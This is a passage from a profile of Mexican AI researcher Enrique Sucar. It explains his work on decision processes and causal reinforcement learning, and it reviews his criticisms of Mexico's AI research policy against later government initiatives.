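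Solving these equations by hand is impractical with thousands of states, so value iteration is used instead. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. In the example, if both values start at zero, they reach 1.9 for being with the user and 0.45 for being away after two rounds, and approach 10 and 8.18 with further rounds.

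All this assumes that the current state is known. When it is uncertain, the robot has to work with probabilities over states, as in the planned rehabilitation program. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is much harder to solve. Sucar worked on this problem with Sergio Serrano, Elizabeth Santiago, José Martínez-Carranza and Eduardo Morales, and in 2021 they published a robot planner that arranges POMDPs in a hierarchy. Hierarchies generally help by splitting one large decision into smaller ones, such as choosing a room before choosing a position in it.

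### Why a correlation is not enough

The probabilities in a Markov decision process describe what happens when the robot acts. Data about other people's actions may not supply them. Suppose a robot studies recordings of people picking up objects, half of which are wet, and the recordings don't show which. The true success rates, again invented, are:

| Object | Firm grip | Light grip |
| --- | --- | --- |
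| Wet | 60% | 30% |
| Dry | 95% | 90% |

A firm grip works better than a light one on both wet and dry objects. But people use it for 90% of the wet objects, which are harder to hold, and only 10% of the dry ones, so in the recordings it succeeds 63.5% of the time, against 84% for a light grip. A robot that copied the grip with the higher overall success rate would choose the wrong one.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, express the difference with two formulas. Applied to the grip, with u standing for wet or dry, they are:

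Observing: P(success | firm) = Σᵤ P(success | firm, u) × P(u | firm)

Acting: P(success | do(firm)) = Σᵤ P(success | firm, u) × P(u)

The "do" means that the robot sets the grip regardless of the object. It then uses firm grips on wet and dry objects equally often, and these succeed 77.5% of the time, compared with 60% for light grips. Wetness is a hidden confounder because it affects both the choice of grip and the result.

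A robot can also avoid the problem by experimenting, because its own choice of grip does not depend on wetness it cannot detect. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, but it needs many attempts. Sucar and Morales's causal work addresses this drawback.

### Causal Q-learning

Q-learning is a common form of reinforcement learning that needs no model of the environment. It keeps a score Q(s, a) for every action in every state and updates the score after each attempt:

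Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α controls how far one result moves the score. Suppose the shortcut's score starts at 0, the delivery robot has already learned that being with the user is worth 10, and α is 0.1. One successful trip raises the shortcut's score only to 0.9. The robot needs many trips to get near the right value, and it also has to try all the useless actions.

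A causal graph can rule some of those actions out. If a robot has ten switches and only two of them have a path of arrows to the lamp in the graph, it can ignore the other eight. Testing each switch ten times would then take 20 attempts instead of 100. Sucar, Morales, Arquímides Méndez-Molina and Ivan Feliciano-Avelino published *Causal Based Q-Learning* in 2020 and, in 2021, a method for selecting actions. Arana-Catania and Guo (2025), in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, cite what is probably one of these papers as using causal models to reduce what the learner has to explore. Two later papers, including *CARL* in 2023, combined reinforcement learning with causal discovery, so the learner can start with an incomplete graph.

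In a related project, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *Playing against Nature*, simulated a doctor looking for the best treatment for a patient. The program received the correct causal graph but had to learn its probabilities. In each round it did the following:

1. It built a causal model from its current estimates.
2. It chose the treatment most likely to produce the desired result according to that model.
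3. It observed a simulated outcome and updated its estimates.

The authors compared the causal program with ordinary Q-learning and with random choice. In one run Q-learning did better, and the causal program was no better than chance until round 11. Over 100 rounds the causal program finished slightly ahead of Q-learning, and over 200 the two performed very similarly. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) reported the 100- and 200-round results again.

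This is a modest benefit from knowing the correct graph in advance. One likely reason is that the Q-learning program chose its own treatments, so no hidden confounder could bias what it learned. Another is that the causal program treated its current estimates as the truth. For example, it might start by estimating that two treatments each have a 50% chance of working, and the better one might fail on its first trial. If the estimate for that treatment drops to a third while the other keeps working 60% of the time, the program may never try the better one again. The paper argues for its method on the grounds that a causal model can explain why the program chose an action and what would have happened otherwise, which a table of Q scores cannot.

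The main weakness of the causal approach is that it depends on the graph, and a wrong graph can be worse than none. If somebody leaves out the arrow from a working switch to the lamp, a program that relies on the graph will never press that switch, and so will never collect the evidence that would correct the error. Ordinary Q-learning, which uses no graph, would eventually find the switch.

Learning the graph as well is difficult because observations alone often cannot determine it. If A causes B and B causes C, the data can look the same as if C caused B and B caused A. An experiment that changes A and checks whether C changes can distinguish the two. The number of possible graphs is another difficulty, rising from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five. Sucar has worked on both difficulties, with Verónica Rodríguez-López on reusing knowledge from related problems when data are scarce,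 and with Gonzalez-Soto and others on a Bayesian method based on random graphs.

A program that keeps probabilities for several graphs can recover from a mistake. Suppose it gives only a 0.1 probability to the switch being connected to the lamp. It presses the switch and the lamp comes on, which happens 80% of the time if they are connected and 5% if they aren't. The probability of a connection rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 0.64. But the program learns this only by pressing the switch, so it still needs to try some actions that look pointless under its most probable graph. This seems a good answer to the objection, though these trials use some of the time that the graph was supposed to save.

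da Costa Cunha and colleagues divide causal reinforcement learning into five areas: learning causal representations, "what if" reasoning about policies, learning from recorded data, transfer between tasks, and explanation. Sucar and Morales's work on exploration cuts across these, and the doctor experiment is closest to explanation. The survey's own tests show much larger gains for causal methods than the doctor experiment did, including 65% higher reward for one method that learns from confounded recordings. Its authors built those test environments specifically to contain causal traps, so the gains show what a causal method can do when there is a trap to avoid. They still count identifying the causal structure, and scaling up to large problems, among the field's main challenges.

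### Recent papers and the textbook

The papers dblp lists for 2024 cover many subjects. With Serrano and Martínez-Carranza, Sucar reviewed methods of transferring knowledge between reinforcement-learning tasks in different domains. This is difficult because the tasks may not share states or actions. For example, a score table for a robot arm with three joints has no entries for an arm with six. With Leonel Lara Estrada and Livia Rasche, he used farmers' data in a probabilistic model to infer when coffee plants in Central America flower, which can happen several times a season. Another 2024 paper was about classifying galaxies by shape.

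His textbook connects most of this work. The first edition came out in 2015 and the second in December 2020, with a 2021 copyright date. *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Sucar, 2021) starts with probability and graph theory, then covers models for inference, models for decisions, and relational, causal and deep models. The second edition is about a hundred pages longer than the first and adds material on POMDPs, causal discovery and deep learning, along with a Python software library. The book is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students in computer science, engineering and physics, and takes an engineering perspective, with applications for each type of model. Sucar also produced a 2011 book on decision theory in artificial intelligence with Morales and Hoey, whose handwashing system had influenced Gesture Therapy.

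### Collaborators and students

Morales is Sucar's most consistent collaborator across the robotics and reinforcement-learning papers. The table lists the main subjects Sucar worked on with his other frequent co-authors at INAOE and elsewhere.

| Co-authors | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| Felipe Orihuela-Espina | Gesture Therapy and brain imaging |
| Jorge Hernández-Franco, Israel Sánchez-Villavicencio | Clinical trials of Gesture Therapy |
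| Jesús Joel Rivas | Recognising pain, anxiety and tiredness in rehabilitation patients |
| Arquímides Méndez-Molina, Ivan Feliciano-Avelino | Causal reinforcement learning |
| Mauricio Gonzalez-Soto, Hugo Jair Escalante | Causal decision-making and games |
| Verónica Rodríguez-López | Reusing knowledge in causal discovery |
| Samuel Montero-Hernández | Causal models of connections in the brain |
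| Sergio Serrano, José Martínez-Carranza | Robot planning and transfer between tasks |
| Jonathan Serrano-Pérez | Hierarchical classification and a Python library for graphical models |
| Pablo Hernandez-Leal, Enrique Munoz de Cote | Opponents who change strategy in repeated games |
| Juan Irving Vasquez-Gomez, Rafael Murrieta-Cid | Choosing camera positions to reconstruct objects in 3D |

Several of Sucar's co-authors were probably his doctoral students, but dblp does not record supervision. The clearest case is Hernandez-Leal, who presented the work on changing opponents at a conference doctoral consortium in 2015, with Sucar and Munoz de Cote as co-authors. Ariel Molina, a co-author of the first Gesture Therapy trial, wrote a master's thesis at INAOE in 2006 on 3D tracking with a single camera.

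## Public statements on AI and science policy in Mexico

Sucar has done most of this work in Mexico. He has spoken publicly about the country's researchers at least twice, at a seminar on AI in March 2017 and in a lecture in Ciudad Juárez some years later. Both times he praised the researchers and criticized the support they get.

### The 2017 seminar

The Scientific and Technological Consultative Forum, an advisory body, organised the seminar on AI in Mexico's future with Conacyt and a US-Mexican science foundation. Bonilla (2017) reported in *México frente al desarrollo de inteligencia artificial* that Sucar said Mexico undoubtedly did good AI research, but in small groups. He said the country lacked critical mass and, unlike other countries, had no strong groups in specific areas.

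He also objected that neither of the two largest research systems, Conacyt's centres and those of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), had a centre devoted entirely to computing and AI, which he found paradoxical at a time like the present. He knew the problem first-hand because INAOE belongs to the Conacyt system and computer science is only one of its four areas. He added that undergraduate courses taught the foundations of AI badly and that companies did little research and development.

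Sucar's remedies began with schools, where he said computing classes at every level taught only how to use software packages. He wanted them to teach computational thinking instead, which means solving problems, thinking abstractly, devising algorithms and handling data. A pupil who has learned it could, for example, write out the steps for sorting a list of names rather than just press the sort button in a spreadsheet program.

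Sucar recommended tougher mathematics in undergraduate computing courses so that more students could go on to graduate study and research. At graduate level he wanted room for frontier research, because Mexico's graduate programmes and research projects tended to be very short-term. His own work shows the difficulty, since he was still planning a large trial of Gesture Therapy six years after publishing the first trial.

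As a researcher, Sucar is not neutral when he asks for more research, and Bonilla reports no figures from the talk. But most of Sucar's complaints are specific enough to check against what has happened since.

Bonilla's article ends with Sucar's remark that "we still know very little about intelligence," including how the human brain works. He called this the great scientific challenge. AI systems have become far more capable since 2017, but that does not explain how human intelligence works.

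### The Ciudad Juárez lecture

Sucar gave the lecture "The social impact of scientific research" to staff and students at the Autonomous University of Ciudad Juárez (UACJ), most likely between 2022 and 2024. UACJ's undated account describes him as an emeritus researcher, a rank he probably reached after 2021, and names Juan Ignacio Camargo Nassar, who left office in 2024, as rector.

Sucar argued that science helps solve humanity's large problems, such as health, global warming, water and energy, and that it is the basis of the technology on which economic development depends.

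When an interviewer asked about the lack of support for science in Mexico, Sucar said that the country had to reach the promised 1% of GDP. He said the target had been in the law at some point but was never respected. He considered the lack of support for turning research into technology and innovation more serious. In his view, publishing articles is useful, but research has a real impact only once it becomes technology, products and companies. He has tried this himself with the company that sells Gesture Therapy.

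He also said that young Mexicans have plenty of potential, and that many leave the country because they lack support and opportunities at home. More money for research would help keep them in Mexico only if some of it paid for jobs, because a country that funds doctorates but has few posts for the graduates ends up training some of them for other countries.

### How the 2017 diagnosis has held up

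Much of what Sucar found missing in 2017 now exists, at least on paper. His complaints about people and companies have held up better.

The clearest change is in specialised centres. UNAM now has a centre for advanced computing, and the Universidad Veracruzana has an institute for AI research. The programme of a government forum, Secihti's *Foro Interinstitucional de Inteligencia Artificial y Supercómputo* (2025), lists the heads of both on a panel about AI and health. The Veracruz institute opened its second international meeting in August 2026, as Al Calor Político reported in *IIIA-UV reúne a especialistas nacionales e internacionales en IA* (2026). The Veracruz institute is outside the two systems Sucar named, so only the UNAM centre directly addresses his complaint.

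The federal government also planned a National AI Laboratory. In 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum said the project was advancing and might be ready to present in October, according to Global Media. An industry alliance then aligned its own proposals with the laboratory, Vocero reported. However, *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, a summary of the government's AI plans published by Aristegui Noticias in September 2026, does not mention the laboratory. It describes a training centre and a team of 100 experts who design public-interest software. The laboratory may have been renamed or delayed.

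The government has mostly relied on networks to bring small groups together. Conahcyt (2024) launched one for scientific supercomputing on 4 September 2024, less than a month before a new president took office. The new administration presented a National Network for AI and High-Performance Computing at the June 2025 forum. Secihti (2026) opened the network's monthly lecture series in January with a talk by Carlos Coello, Sucar's successor as president of the Mexican Academy of Computing. In June 2026 the ministry and the federal digital agency signed a letter of intent with universities and public research centres for a national computing and AI cluster. Secihti (2026) described the cluster as a way to strengthen the existing network, and Mexico Now's *SECIHTI presents new Computing and Artificial Intelligence Cluster* reported plans for nodes at at least nine institutions.

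A new supercomputer, Coatlicue, is to head the network. Vocero reports that it will have 14,480 graphics processors, perform 314 quadrillion operations per second and cost 6 billion pesos. This one-time cost is large for a single machine, but it is less than a fiftieth of the 1% target, which comes to about 350 billion pesos a year based on Mexico's annual GDP of roughly 35 trillion.

Limited computing power is a real weakness in Mexico, although it was not among the complaints Bonilla reported in 2017. *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, 2026) puts the country below the Latin American average on this measure. But a supercomputer does not create critical mass, which depends on having enough people working on the same problems.

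Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues found that Mexico does well for its region in AI research and scores about 15 points above the regional average for specialised talent. They also cite a 2018 count of 464 members of the National System of Researchers who specialised in big data and AI. These findings fit Sucar's view that Mexico's research is good, but they do not show whether the groups were too small, because 464 people could form ten strong centres or a hundred groups of four or five.

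The same study supports what he said in Ciudad Juárez about young people leaving. Since 2019 Mexico, like most of Latin America, has lost more AI specialists than it has attracted. Its specialists' skills are still mainly in pattern recognition and decision trees, while the leaders in the field, the United States, China and the European Union, concentrate on training models and processing language.

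The study's best figures on companies come from a 2024 survey by Cisco, the network equipment firm. Only 27% of Mexican companies thought they had staff trained to adapt to AI, and Cisco put 13% in its top category for readiness. These figures measure readiness, partly by the companies' own account, and don't show how much research companies do, but they are consistent with Sucar's complaint.

Teaching is harder to judge. According to Aristegui Noticias, the public AI training centre enrolled 10,000 students in its first intake and offers free courses in partnership with 14 global technology companies. But Sucar asked for changes to ordinary schooling and degree courses, which take much longer to have an effect. A child who started school at six in 2017 is about 15 now, so even an immediate reform could not yet have produced researchers. The networks and the supercomputer do not by themselves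 solve the problem of short project horizons.

### From a missing strategy to a weak one

In an article accepted in November 2025 and published on 1 March 2026, Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues concluded that Mexico's main structural weakness was the lack of a comprehensive national AI strategy, together with digital policies that stop and start with each six-year presidency. The first part of that finding is out of date because the government presented a National AI Plan in April.

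Yet the April plan does not seem to have completed Mexico's national AI policy. In August the science ministry was still developing one with the digital agency, according to Secihti's *La IA no sólo acelera la ciencia* (2026). In October a newspaper column, Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), said Mexico was publishing its first national AI strategy and called the strategy late. That strategy could be the result of the ministry's work, or the April plan under another name.

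The government of Enrique Peña Nieto had already launched an AI strategy in March 2018, its last year in office, but the next government did not build on it. The 2024 supercomputing network also appeared just before a change of president, but the governing party stayed in power and the idea survived in a new form.

A comparison of ten middle-income economies by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, suggests that carrying out policy is now the larger problem. El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reported these scores:

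| Measure | Mexico | Some of the others | Mexico's place among the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy capacity (out of 100) | 35 | Brazil 88, India 96 | last |
| AI infrastructure (out of 100) | 52.10 | Brazil 65.50, India 63.31 | above Kenya and Nigeria |
| Resilience (out of 100) | 32.22 | South Africa 40.81, Colombia 50.28 | last |
| Development and diffusion of AI (out of 100) | 34.07 | Colombia 35.33, Indonesia 44.09 | last |
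| IMF preparedness index (out of 1) | 0.532 | Thailand 0.536 | second |

The first four rows use data from 2025, before the plan. The policy score partly measures whether a government has a vision for AI, so it will probably rise in the next edition. A published plan is much less likely to improve the score for development and diffusion, which depends on skilled people and on companies using AI. This score is also the closest to Sucar's complaints. Mexico does better on the IMF index because it covers general conditions such as digital infrastructure and the labour market.

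In the most recent assessment, from November 2026, specialists also criticised the government's AI efforts as scattered and poorly coordinated, according to Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* (2026). Sucar's complaint about the 1% target, which Mexico wrote into law and then ignored, was likewise about a failure to carry out policy.

### A policy centred on rights

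Sucar's remedies nearly all concern research capacity. In *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) started from the questions of whom AI might harm and who gets a say in its use. They were Mexican experts, some of whom the government had nominated to an international partnership on AI and others from a feminist research network. They wrote mainly for the president, legislators and judges, and were not responding to Sucar.

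They wanted the groups most likely to be harmed, such as indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and platform workers, to take part in decisions about AI. They also called for risk assessments before, during and after a system's use, for rules on police and military AI, and for ways to compensate people it harms. They criticised the 2018 strategy for concentrating on commerce and industry.

The two agendas overlap on research. Ricaurte and colleagues recommended significant investment in AI education and research, and new research jobs in universities and the public sector. But their idea of talent is broader than Sucar's and includes people trained in law, the humanities and social science.

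The approaches would address facial recognition differently. Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues mention its use in Mexican public security, where the data protection authority pointed to serious gaps in privacy and accountability. Sucar's remedies would give the country more people who can build such a system or measure its errors, but would not determine whether the police should use it. The rules proposed by Ricaurte and colleagues could settle that question, although people with technical training would still have to do the audits.

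Recent government statements draw on both concerns. On 29 January 2026, the science ministry, Secihti, and the digital agency issued an ethics declaration, the *Principios de Chapultepec* (Secihti, 2026). Under its principles, a human must be responsible for every automated public decision, and algorithms must be transparent. At the launch, the science minister, Rosaura Ruiz, warned that misuse of AI could perpetuate inequality and create new kinds of discrimination (Secihti, 2026). Ruiz's four principles for AI in science, from August, are closer to Sucar's concerns. They are shared public computing, responsible data governance, scientific validation of results, and training people to use AI tools and judge them critically.

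Ruiz also argued that a correct prediction is not necessarily an explanation. Sucar works on a technical version of that problem and discussed it in *Beyond Predictions*, a talk he gave in October 2023 at an astrophysics institute in the Canary Islands. He presented causal models as a way to reason about alternative situations, with examples from brain connectivity, COVID-19 and robotics. His 2021 lecture to the Mexican robotics congress, *Causal Models in Robotics*, was also technical. Searches in Spanish found no public statement by Sucar on AI ethics, regulation, safety or catastrophic risk.
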